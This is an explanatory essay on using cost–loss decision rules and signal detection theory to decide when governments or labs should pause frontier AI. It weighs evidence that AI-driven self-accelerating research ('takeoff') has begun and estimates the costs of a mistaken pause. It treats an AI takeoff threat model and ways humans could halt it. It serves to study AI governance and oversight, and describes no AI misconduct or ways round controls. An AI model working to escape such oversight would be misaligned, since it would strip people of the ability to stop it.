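# Cost–loss models for deciding when to pause AI on evidence of takeoff

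## The cost–loss rule and the decision to pause AI

The cost–loss model is a method for deciding when to take a precaution against an event that may not happen. Meteorologists developed it for people whose work depends on the weather, such as fruit growers who can protect an orchard from frost or highway authorities that can grit a road before it ices over. They can either pay a cost, C, for protection or risk a loss, L, if the bad weather arrives. The model's rule is to protect when the probability of the event exceeds C divided by L.

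The same arithmetic applies to the decision to pause AI. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If this loop starts to speed itself up, governments and companies may want to pause work on the most capable models, and they will have to decide while still unsure whether the speed-up has begun. Pausing unnecessarily would forgo the benefits of faster progress, and pausing too late might not prevent the damage. Given estimates of both losses, the cost–loss rule gives the probability of a speed-up above which pausing has the lower expected loss.

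### The expense table

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, includes the example of ice on a road. A highway authority must decide in the evening whether to send out gritting lorries. If it sends them, it pays C whatever the weather. If it doesn't, accidents and delays cost L if ice forms, and it pays nothing if no ice forms.

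| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the road | C | C |
| Do not grit | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of ice. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. Not gritting costs L if ice forms, so its expected cost is pL. Gritting has the lower expected cost when C < pL, which is when p > C/L. The ratio C/L is the action threshold, p*, and the rule is to act when p is above it. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a gritting run that costs 1,000 against a loss of 8,000 has the same threshold as one that costs a million against eight million.

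The few real cases with published figures have low thresholds. Richardson collects cost–loss ratios of 0.125 for winter road gritting, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.03 for raisin drying. An authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. On nights when the chance is only just above that level, about seven in eight gritting trips will turn out to be unnecessary. The policy can still be a good one, because an authority that avoided every unnecessary trip would lose far more on the icy roads it left ungritted.

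People who find a one-in-eight trigger too sensitive often prefer to wait until the event is more likely than not. That threshold implies a cost–loss ratio of 0.5, meaning that the loss is only twice the cost of protection. Carter (1972) makes this point about yes-or-no forecasts in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*. A forecaster who announces bad weather only when its probability passes 0.5 is in effect assuming that users have a ratio of 0.5.

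Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces a structure similar to the cost–loss model back to 1922, when Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham each published a version for yes-or-no forecasts. Thompson put the problem in its familiar form in 1950, as an application of "the principle of calculated risk". Allan Murphy connected the model to the scoring of forecasts in the 1960s and in 1977 defined a measure of a forecast's economic value. That measure was largely unused until Richardson and Wilks arrived at it again around 2000. Economists also adopted the cost–loss table. Lazo (2004), following Nelson and Winter, presents it with frost as the event and a lost crop as the loss.

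In 1950, the same year as Thompson, Gringorten reached an equivalent model and used it to argue that forecasters and decision makers should keep to separate jobs. The forecaster supplies the probability p, and the user, who knows the business, supplies the cost C and the loss L. A forecaster who says only "ice" or "no ice" has chosen a threshold for every user without knowing what any of them stands to lose. An AI company or government institute that declared "takeoff has begun" or "takeoff has not begun" would be doing the same thing. If it stated a probability instead, each government could apply its own C/L ratio.

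### Probability and odds

People discussing AI risk usually make this comparison differently. They divide the harm of a needless pause by the harm of a missed one. This is valid, but the result is odds, which are easy to mistake for a probability.

If C = 1 and L = 10, the first form of the rule gives a threshold of 1/10, or 10 percent. Each error can also be measured by its regret, the extra cost compared with what someone with perfect foresight would have paid. An authority that grits a dry road pays 1 when it would have paid nothing with perfect foresight, so the regret of a false alarm is 1. An authority that leaves an icy road ungritted loses 10 when it would have paid 1 for grit with perfect foresight, so the regret of a miss is L − C, which is 9.

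Acting is better when the expected regret of a miss, 9p, exceeds the expected regret of a false alarm, 1 × (1 − p). This rearranges to p/(1 − p) > 1/9, where the left-hand side is the odds of the event. Odds of 1 to 9 equal a probability of 10 percent, so the threshold is the same either way.

Richardson's general formula allows a different cost for each of the four combinations of action and outcome. Its threshold is the regret of a false alarm divided by the sum of the regrets of a false alarm and a miss, here 1/(1 + 9).

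Mistaking the odds for a probability does little harm when the ratio of C to L is low. Somebody who read odds of 1/9 as a probability would wait for 11 percent instead of 10. The error grows at higher ratios. With C = 1 and L = 2, the true threshold is 50 percent. Both regrets equal 1, so the odds are 1 to 1, and somebody who read that as a probability would wait for complete certainty and never act. A claim that a missed takeoff would be so many times worse than a mistaken pause is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says whether the loss is gross or excludes what a pause would have cost anyway. The odds form is useful for updating on new evidence, because likelihood ratios, which measure the strength of evidence, multiply odds directly.

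### Takeoff as the event

When the table is applied to AI, the event is takeoff, or self-accelerating AI progress. In takeoff, AI systems do enough of the AI research that each generation speeds up the development of the next.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of this condition. In its model, once AI does all the research, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on a ratio r. The numerator measures how much more progress comes from more research labour, and the denominator measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. When r is above 1, the growth rate of software capability rises as capability rises. When r equals 1, the growth rate is constant, and when r is below 1, it falls. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for takeoff, because progress could still slow if the remaining ideas were too hard to find.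 Takeoff also doesn't require a mathematical "singularity", in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. The paper shows that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents a singularity, but growth still accelerates when r is above 1.

"Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" have narrower meanings than "takeoff". *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Takeoff could begin before that, while people still chose the research directions. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reserves "intelligence explosion" for progress that packs years of advances into months or less, and takeoff could begin without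 ever becoming that fast.

These differences matter because the published numbers are probabilities of different events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. His forecast is for the stricter event by a future date, whereas the p in the table is the credence that takeoff has already begun. Someone could share Clark's forecast and still set p at 2 percent.

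The evidence of late 2026 makes this a practical question. In August Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. GovAI cites this figure near the top of its case for urgency. By the middle of August, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday. Li and colleagues, who report the OpenAI figure, deny that such numbers establish a self-accelerating loop, because they measure activity rather than returns to research, and because computing power grew over the same period while people continued to steer the work. In June Anthropic said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". The GovAI paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless recommends that policymakers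 build the option of shutting down high-stakes AI research experiments and prepare agreements for pacing progress, which means slowing it by rule without a halt. A threshold is useful here because the evidence leaves it unclear whether takeoff has begun.

### A pause as the protective action

A pause is a halt to improving frontier AI capabilities, with a stated length and coverage. Existing models stay in use unless the terms restrict them. The definition includes length and coverage because C, the cost of pausing, can't be given a value without them. A six-month halt at one company would have a different cost from a three-year halt across several countries.

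The length of a pause affects its security as well as its cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing, and a developer that trails the leader could use that power to catch up. If everyone complies, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but a little under six after 24 months. A pause that looks secure in its first year may therefore be much easier to break in its third.

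How many laboratories pause matters at least as much. Anthropic argues in its essay that one laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and would mainly change who leads. A pause by several laboratories in several countries would require each to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The cost–loss threshold could supply only the trigger.

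With both terms fixed, the table reads as follows.

| | Takeoff has begun | Takeoff has not begun |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | C | C (false alarm) |
| No pause | L (miss) | 0 |

The zero in the corner is the baseline from which the other costs are measured, and it does not mean that AI without takeoff is harmless. Richardson points out that setting the default outcome to zero never changes the answer.

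L needs more care because it depends on a second probability. An untreated icy road causes losses fairly reliably, but takeoff might cause a catastrophe or might turn out well. If q is the probability of catastrophe given that takeoff has begun and nobody halts it, and V is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, then L = qV.

Mixing up p and q can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose V is 1,000 units, q is 10 percent and a pause costs 5 units. Then L is 100 units and the threshold C/L is 5 percent, so a decision maker whose credence in takeoff is 20 percent should pause. That person would wrongly decide against pausing if they multiplied 20 percent by 10 percent to get the overall chance of catastrophe, 2 percent, and compared it with the 5 percent threshold. This counts q twice, because L already includes it. The 2 percent should be compared with C/V, which is 0.5 percent, and that comparison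 also favors a pause.

The same distinction applies to surveys of expert opinion. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), most participants thought that automating AI research carried serious risks, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. Those answers are relevant to q and to whether takeoff is possible, but they don't show how likely participants thought it was that takeoff had begun.

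### What the simple model leaves out

The table has two acts and two states. It assumes that the number in every cell is known, that protective action at cost C prevents the entire loss, and that the decision maker cares only about expected cost. All of these are simplifications for AI, though some matter more than others.

Governments have options short of a pause, such as closer inspection and pacing, but the rule can still be used to compare a particular pause with the best alternative. Takeoff may be gradual, in which case one can set a level of acceleration that counts as its start. The assumption that a pause prevents the whole loss is less realistic, because some developers may continue in secret or outside an agreement. The cost of the pause should then be divided by only the part of the loss it prevents, which raises the probability of takeoff needed to justify pausing.

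The rule's weakest assumption is that C and L are known. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, include human suffering in the loss from a natural disaster, but they grant that the method works only if that loss can in principle be given a numerical value. For AI, estimates of both C and L differ enormously. The model cannot settle those differences, but it does show how much each one matters. If two people agree on C but their estimates of L differ tenfold, their thresholds for pausing also differ tenfold.

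The table also covers only a single decision. A fruit grower faces a whole season of cold nights, and Wilks describes how to treat such a sequence by working backwards from the last night, while allowing for the crop dying only once. The simple rule holds on the last night. On earlier nights, the best choice also depends on what the grower may learn the next day. The same is true for a government that could pause AI this month or next.

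### Deciding once

The most serious objection is that takeoff begins at most once. Carter reports that Thompson and Brier's 1955 version of the rule was for "repetitive" operations and aimed to minimise expense over the long run. A highway authority that follows the rule for twenty winters will very probably spend less than one that does not, because the unlucky nights average out. A government has no series of takeoffs over which its mistakes could cancel, so it is unclear why an average should guide its decision.

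The rule's derivation does not rely on repeated decisions, since it compared two expected costs on a single evening. Wilks counts "one-off situations" among the decisions that the method covers, and he follows the meteorologist Edward Epstein in treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a long-run frequency. Under Epstein's test for such beliefs, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at one third should be equally content with either side of a small bet at two to one. A forecaster can also hold a belief of this kind about an event that happens only once. Palmer and Richardson's examples include a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. The probability of landfall matters just as much to that governor even though the choice may come only once in a career.

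Repetition does justify counting in money, because the sums average out over many nights and an authority can safely treat a loss of 10 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 1. That may not be safe for a single decision with high stakes. Expected-utility theory therefore replaces the sums with utilities, numbers that express how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. In the procedure Richardson describes, the best outcome (no event, no protection) has a utility of 1 and the worst (the unprotected loss) has a utility of 0. The decision maker is then asked what chance of the worst outcome, with the best outcome otherwise, would make the gamble exactly as acceptable as paying C for certain. That chance is the threshold, which equals 1 minus the utility of paying C and doesn't depend on the decision being repeated.

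For most people this lowers the threshold. Suppose a decision maker has 12 units of wealth and logarithmic utility, so that each halving of wealth reduces utility by the same amount. With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 4.9 percent, because the loss would leave only 2 units. With 100 units of wealth, the threshold is 9.5 percent, close to the risk-neutral 10 percent. Risk aversion matters when the loss is large relative to total wealth. Carter similarly observes that, in weather decisions, operators with too little capital to survive a run of bad luck do well to protect more often than the long-run rule implies.

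The loss from an AI catastrophe would be large relative to everything people have, so a risk-averse government should pause at a lower credence than C/L suggests. It has to work out the utility of the catastrophe before multiplying by q, because L is already an average over catastrophe and no catastrophe and is therefore smaller than the worst-case loss. Take the person with 12 units again, with V = 10, q = 50 percent and C = 1. L is then 5 and the risk-neutral threshold is 20 percent. Treating L as a sure loss of 5 gives a risk-averse threshold of about 16 percent. Taking the utility of the catastrophe before multiplying by q gives a threshold a little under 10 percent.

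The expected-utility reply tells people how to act consistently on their beliefs and preferences, but it cannot supply either. Rain forecasters can check their beliefs against a record. Wilks mentions about 12,000 American forecasts from half a year around 1980. Nobody has such a record for takeoff. Before the new rain forecasts of the 1960s had been checked this way, Epstein thought that when they gave a 50 percent chance of rain, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. An estimate of the probability of takeoff is at least as uncertain. If the choice has to be made today, only the average of such a range matters in the expected-utility calculation, but a wide range is a good reason to look for more evidence.

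Some people will reject the procedure because they think no cost is too high to avoid extinction. In the model, their threshold is zero, so they must pause on any nonzero credence. But they must then also take every precaution against every other remote chance of extinction, including any chance that a pause creates.

That last possibility also qualifies the case for caution. Risk aversion lowers the threshold for pausing only because the top row of the table assumes that pausing costs C whatever happens. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If that is a real prospect, pausing is also risky, and a risk-averse government has to compare the worst outcomes in both rows to tell whether risk aversion favors a pause.

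## How evidence should move the credence that takeoff has begun

To apply the cost–loss rule, governments have to form a credence, p, from benchmark scores, company statistics and audits. The figures in all three can rise quickly whether or not takeoff has begun. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 text, deals with decisions based on this kind of ambiguous evidence. It separates how informative a signal is from how ready someone should be to act on it, which are easy to confuse.

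### Readings with and without takeoff

Suppose an indicator gives a single number, such as how much faster a benchmark score is rising than it used to. Its readings vary around one average without takeoff and around a higher average with it. These two distributions overlap, so some readings could have come from either.

The discriminability of an indicator, d′, is the difference between its average value when takeoff has begun and its average value when takeoff hasn't, divided by the standard deviation. The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that the standard deviation is the same in both cases. In that version, an indicator with a d′ of 0 can't help tell whether takeoff has begun.

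A decision maker chooses a criterion, the indicator reading above which to act. The hit rate is the chance that the reading exceeds the criterion if takeoff has begun, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it does if takeoff has not begun. With bell-shaped distributions and a d′ of 1, a criterion halfway between the averages gives a hit rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent. Raising the criterion by one standard deviation cuts the false-alarm rate to 7 percent but also cuts the hit rate to 31 percent.

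The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. At a d′ of 2, for example, the halfway criterion gives 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms. Changing the criterion only moves the decision maker along this curve, so they need a better indicator to get more hits without more false alarms.

### The best criterion

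The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability if takeoff has begun divided by its probability if takeoff has not begun. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a prior credence of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, a credence of 25 percent.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies signal detection theory to AI governance and gives the criterion that minimises expected cost. With p₀ as the prior credence, the rule is to act when

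likelihood ratio > [(1 − p₀) / p₀] × [regret of a false alarm / regret of a miss].

For a pause, the regret of a false alarm is C and the regret of a miss is L − C, so the evidence justifies pausing when its likelihood ratio exceeds C/(L − C) divided by the prior odds of takeoff. Multiplying both sides by the prior odds shows that the updated odds must exceed C/(L − C), which is the cost–loss rule p > C/L written in odds. The only difference is that the likelihood-ratio form can be used to work out in advance how strong the evidence would have to be.

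Suppose C = 1 and L = 5, so that the action threshold is 20 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 9 × 1/4, or 2.25. A ratio of 3 is enough, since it raises the credence to 25 percent. With a prior of 1 percent, the required ratio would be almost 25. People who agree on the costs and on the strength of the evidence can therefore disagree about pausing because their priors differ.

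### Acting or permitting without waiting

Kaivanto's main interest is in two principles that people usually treat as rivals. The precautionary principle, in the weak form of the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The innovation principle, in its weak form, requires regulators to count everything society loses when they block a new technology. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible, because each describes one end of the same model. (Stronger versions, which admit no trade-offs at all, do conflict.)

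If missing a real danger has a far higher expected cost than a false alarm, the best criterion is so low that almost any reading would exceed it, so the regulator should intervene at once without waiting for one. If a false alarm has the far higher expected cost, almost no reading would exceed the criterion, and the regulator should permit the technology at once. Between these extremes the reading can change the decision, and Kaivanto advises the regulator to wait and monitor.

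How much worse a miss must be than a false alarm depends on d′. In the table below, "almost any reading" means 99 percent of the readings that would occur without takeoff. Kaivanto's illustration uses about 99.7 percent. The middle column shows the required ratio of the expected regret of a miss to that of a false alarm, after weighting each by its prior probability. The last column converts this ratio into a loss, L, for a prior of 10 percent.

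| d′ of the indicator | Ratio of expected regrets needed to act at once | L needed, with a 10 percent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | about 34 times C |
| 1 | 17 | about 150 times C |
| 2 | 775 | about 7,000 times C |

The same ratios, reversed, justify permitting immediately. Poor evidence therefore makes it easier to justify an immediate decision in either direction, because a reading from a poor indicator would rarely change the decision. As d′ approaches 0, even a slight difference between the expected regrets is enough to justify deciding without a reading. Kaivanto expects this to polarise a public that has stopped trusting the science, with those who think a miss is worse than a false alarm wanting the technology stopped and everyone else wanting it unrestricted.

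Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will contest every input to the model. He also doubts that anyone can identify the error costs for general-purpose AI models, because their uses are open-ended. This is a serious problem for estimating C and L, but it doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how probable the evidence is if takeoff has begun and how probable it is if takeoff hasn't.

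### AI-written code

Nobody has measured d′ for any indicator of takeoff, so the likelihood ratios have to come from judgement. The best way to judge them is to ask how probable the observed reading would be if takeoff had not begun.

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A share this high is very likely if takeoff has begun, but it is also likely if coding agents are merely competent and cheap. If its probability is 95 percent with takeoff and 80 percent without, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a credence of 10 percent to just under 12. A low share would be more informative. On the same assumptions, its probabilities are 5 percent with takeoff and 20 percent without, so the ratio is 0.25 and a credence of 10 percent falls below 3.

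The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If writing code takes 30 percent of researchers' time and AI cuts that time to zero, research becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 percent of the work remains. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic's figures on output are more relevant. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that using the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if output did increase fourfold, the gain could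 have come from a single large improvement in tools, with no further acceleration to follow.

Anthropic also chose which figures to publish. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in Anthropic's essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Even a company that sincerely believes in takeoff will tend to publish its most striking figures whether or not takeoff has begun, which brings their likelihood ratio closer to 1.

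### Performance on research tasks

Tests by outsiders avoid some of this selection. The best known is run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The original version showed horizons doubling every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

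In takeoff the doubling time should keep shrinking, so a steady doubling time, however short, is not evidence of self-acceleration. The doubling time did shrink earlier, from about seven months to about four, but developers were then spending much more on reinforcement learning, which could explain the change without takeoff. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up it measured mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy.

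The two explanations make different predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. Takeoff implies no such slowdown. Growth had not slowed by November, which counts somewhat against the reinforcement-learning explanation, though the forecast covers another year. The earlier drop in doubling time from seven months to four was probably not a measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis under various assumptions about human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

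Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress would therefore look like acceleration while models passed through the easier range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a curve that bends upwards might reflect the measure and not the capability. This is a good reason to distrust the shape of any single curve, but a weaker reason to distrust a direct measurement of how much time researchers save.

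Longer horizons on benchmarks also don't translate directly into longer tasks at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The largest gaps are in judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If takeoff requires AI to choose research directions, these results are evidence against it. Anthropic replies in its June essay that most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so acceleration could compound even if people kept choosing the directions.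 Someone who accepts that reply should treat the gap in judgement as only weak evidence against takeoff.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement, the design of experiments. Models proposed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The baseline was the best human attempt at each problem, from a pool of 24 experts working under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

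That result sounds like takeoff, but another from the same runs does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores, ignoring computing time, performance had doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant break. They also withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks to imitate real research more closely. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tested, but with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

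None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The test was probably too short or too narrow to show originality in anyone, so the models' result should count little against takeoff, even if self-sustaining progress needs original ideas, as some forecasters think.

TasteVal measures something that takeoff would need. It can't show whether research inside the companies has sped up as a result.

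### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR examined that question directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's composite benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the data. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

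An invented example shows how much the choice of analysis matters. Suppose measured acceleration would average 1.3 without takeoff and 2 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, so that d′ is 1.4. The reading of 1.9 then has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises a credence of 10 percent to 18 percent, while the reading of 1.4 has a ratio of about 0.5 and lowers it to 5 percent. Readings at the ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, would move the same initial credence to 2 percent and 79 percent.

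*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Another rival explanation is a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that the public models alone could fit that explanation but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data do not. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Such a jump would weaken the evidence for takeoff but not eliminate it.

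A company can double its research speed without continuing to accelerate, so a speedup does not by itself show that takeoff has begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence for the first step. On the second, he thinks a doubling of speed refutes the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have prevented any large gain, but such a shortage could still appear later. He therefore made a large update towards early automation of AI research and only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

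Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97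 from one of its leading indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters to a company that must either trigger its policy or not, but it should make almost no difference to anyone's credence. In the invented example, a reading of 1.97 gives a credence of 21 percent and a reading of 2 gives 23 percent. This is another reason for companies to publish their estimates along with the verdict.

### Indicators with a common cause

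Multiplying the indicators' likelihood ratios is valid only if the indicators are independent. Three independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise a credence of 10 percent to 75 percent.

Multiplying the indicators' likelihood ratios is valid only if the indicators are independent given whether takeoff has begun. Time horizons, the TasteVal efficiency scores and Anthropic's benchmark index are not, because they are measured on many of the same models, mostly with problems that have checkable answers. If better reinforcement learning raised one of them without takeoff, it probably raised the others too.

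The correct procedure is to multiply the first indicator's ratio by the ratio of the second given the first, and so on. If each of the three indicators has a d′ of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, three readings that would each have a ratio of 3 alone have a combined ratio of only about 3.5. The credence then rises to 28 percent, instead of the 75 percent it would reach if the errors were independent.

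An indicator with different sources of error would provide the most useful additional evidence. A rise in models' research judgement, or in the pace of work that is hard to check automatically, would be harder to attribute to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Results that count against takeoff, such as METR's failed evaluation designs, also belong in the product, with likelihood ratios below 1.

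### When d′ is poorly known

Uncertainty about d′ changes how far a given reading should move the credence, but the action threshold stays at C/L. If d′ is 0.5, a reading two standard deviations above the no-takeoff average has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which raises a prior of 10 percent to 21 percent. If d′ is 2, the same reading has a ratio of 7.4, which raises the prior to 45 percent. Someone who thinks these two values equally likely can average the ratios, because the no-takeoff distribution is the same in both cases. The average is 4.9, which gives a credence of 35 percent.

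For AI, the no-takeoff distribution is the harder one to know, because there is no record of how fast progress would have been with the same money, chips and training methods but without AI doing research. This limits how far even an extreme reading can raise the credence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that, without takeoff, some other cause would produce exactly the readings that takeoff would. Any reading is then at least a fifth as probable without takeoff as with it, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 5. If the credence starts at 10 percent, no reading from that indicator can justify raising it above 36 percent.

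Investigators can raise this limit by ruling out other causes, but higher scores won't raise it. METR's finding about training compute is valuable for that reason. If investigators could cut the chance of an equally good alternative explanation from 20 percent to 10, the largest possible likelihood ratio would double to 10 and the highest credence would rise to 53 percent. A government with a 40 percent threshold could then pause on a high enough reading from that indicator, whereas no reading from it would have been enough before.

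## What a mistaken pause would cost

If takeoff has not begun, the cost of a pause, C, is the ordinary progress that it delays or prevents. The estimates here are for a one-year pause that covers frontier training at every leading developer and leaves existing models in use. No such pause has happened, so any estimate has to start from the parts of C: delayed services, idle computing power, delayed medical progress, ground lost to rivals, and enforcement.

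Some losses to companies are not losses to society. If customers leave a paused company for a competitor, the competitor gains the revenue that the company loses, and this transfer doesn't belong in C. If a better diagnostic tool reaches hospitals a year late, nobody gains, so the loss is a real cost. Some real costs are temporary, since software can catch up with the quality it would have reached without a pause. Others are permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom the tool would have saved during the delay.

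### Delayed services

Suppose better AI models would eventually raise world output by 2 percent, and a pause delays the whole rise by one year. Each part of the gain arrives a year late, so the world loses a year of it. These losses add up to 2 percent of one year's output, whether the rise would have taken five years or thirty. Discounting the future and any catching up after the pause both reduce the total.

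Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the losses to an AI laboratory's customers in more detail. At full speed, the laboratory uses 45 percent of its computing power, or compute, to serve customers, 50 percent to make models more capable, and 5 percent for safety research. The monthly value of its services is proportional to the square root of model quality times customer compute, so four times the compute doubles the value. Compute doubles every six months, and quality rises tenfold during an 18-month takeoff. Gan adds up the monthly values, discounted at 3 percent a year, and compares the total under each policy with the total at full speed.

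In the policies Gan compares, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development path with a delay. Compute quadruples in a year, so after a full year's pause the same capability research takes an eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half. Customers lose the most when all the spare compute goes to safety research. They then receive nothing for 30 months, losing all the value of the first two years of services and 13 percent of the value over five years. They lose the least in a version that relies on a more optimistic assumption about how productive safety research is. In that version they receive nothing for 7.5 months and then get 39 percent of compute, losing 52 percent of the value over two years and 4.1 percent over five.

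The percentage loss is much larger over two years than over five because the first two years contain so little of the total value. Growing compute and better models make five years of services worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. In the version with the smallest loss, customers lose 52 percent of the two-year value during the first two years. Their loss over all five years is equal to 56 percent of the two-year value, but only 4.1 percent of the five-year value. A percentage for C therefore means little unless the period is given.

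These policies cut customers off for months, whereas an ordinary pause would leave existing models in use. In one version, Gan assumes that customers get no service during a year-long halt and most of the compute afterwards, and finds losses of 4.7 percent over five years and 51 percent over two. Rerunning the same equations with customers keeping their usual 45 percent of compute during the halt lowers the losses to about 3.6 and 36 percent. If customers get all the compute during the halt, the losses are about 3 and 28 percent. They still lose something because their models are older than they would have been without the halt.

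The five-year figures are low partly because capability in Gan's model stops rising once AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the delayed laboratory eventually catches up. Ordinary progress may have no foreseeable limit. If quality instead rose tenfold every five years, customers who stayed a year behind would receive services worth about 21 percent less in every later month, and a longer accounting period would not reduce that percentage.

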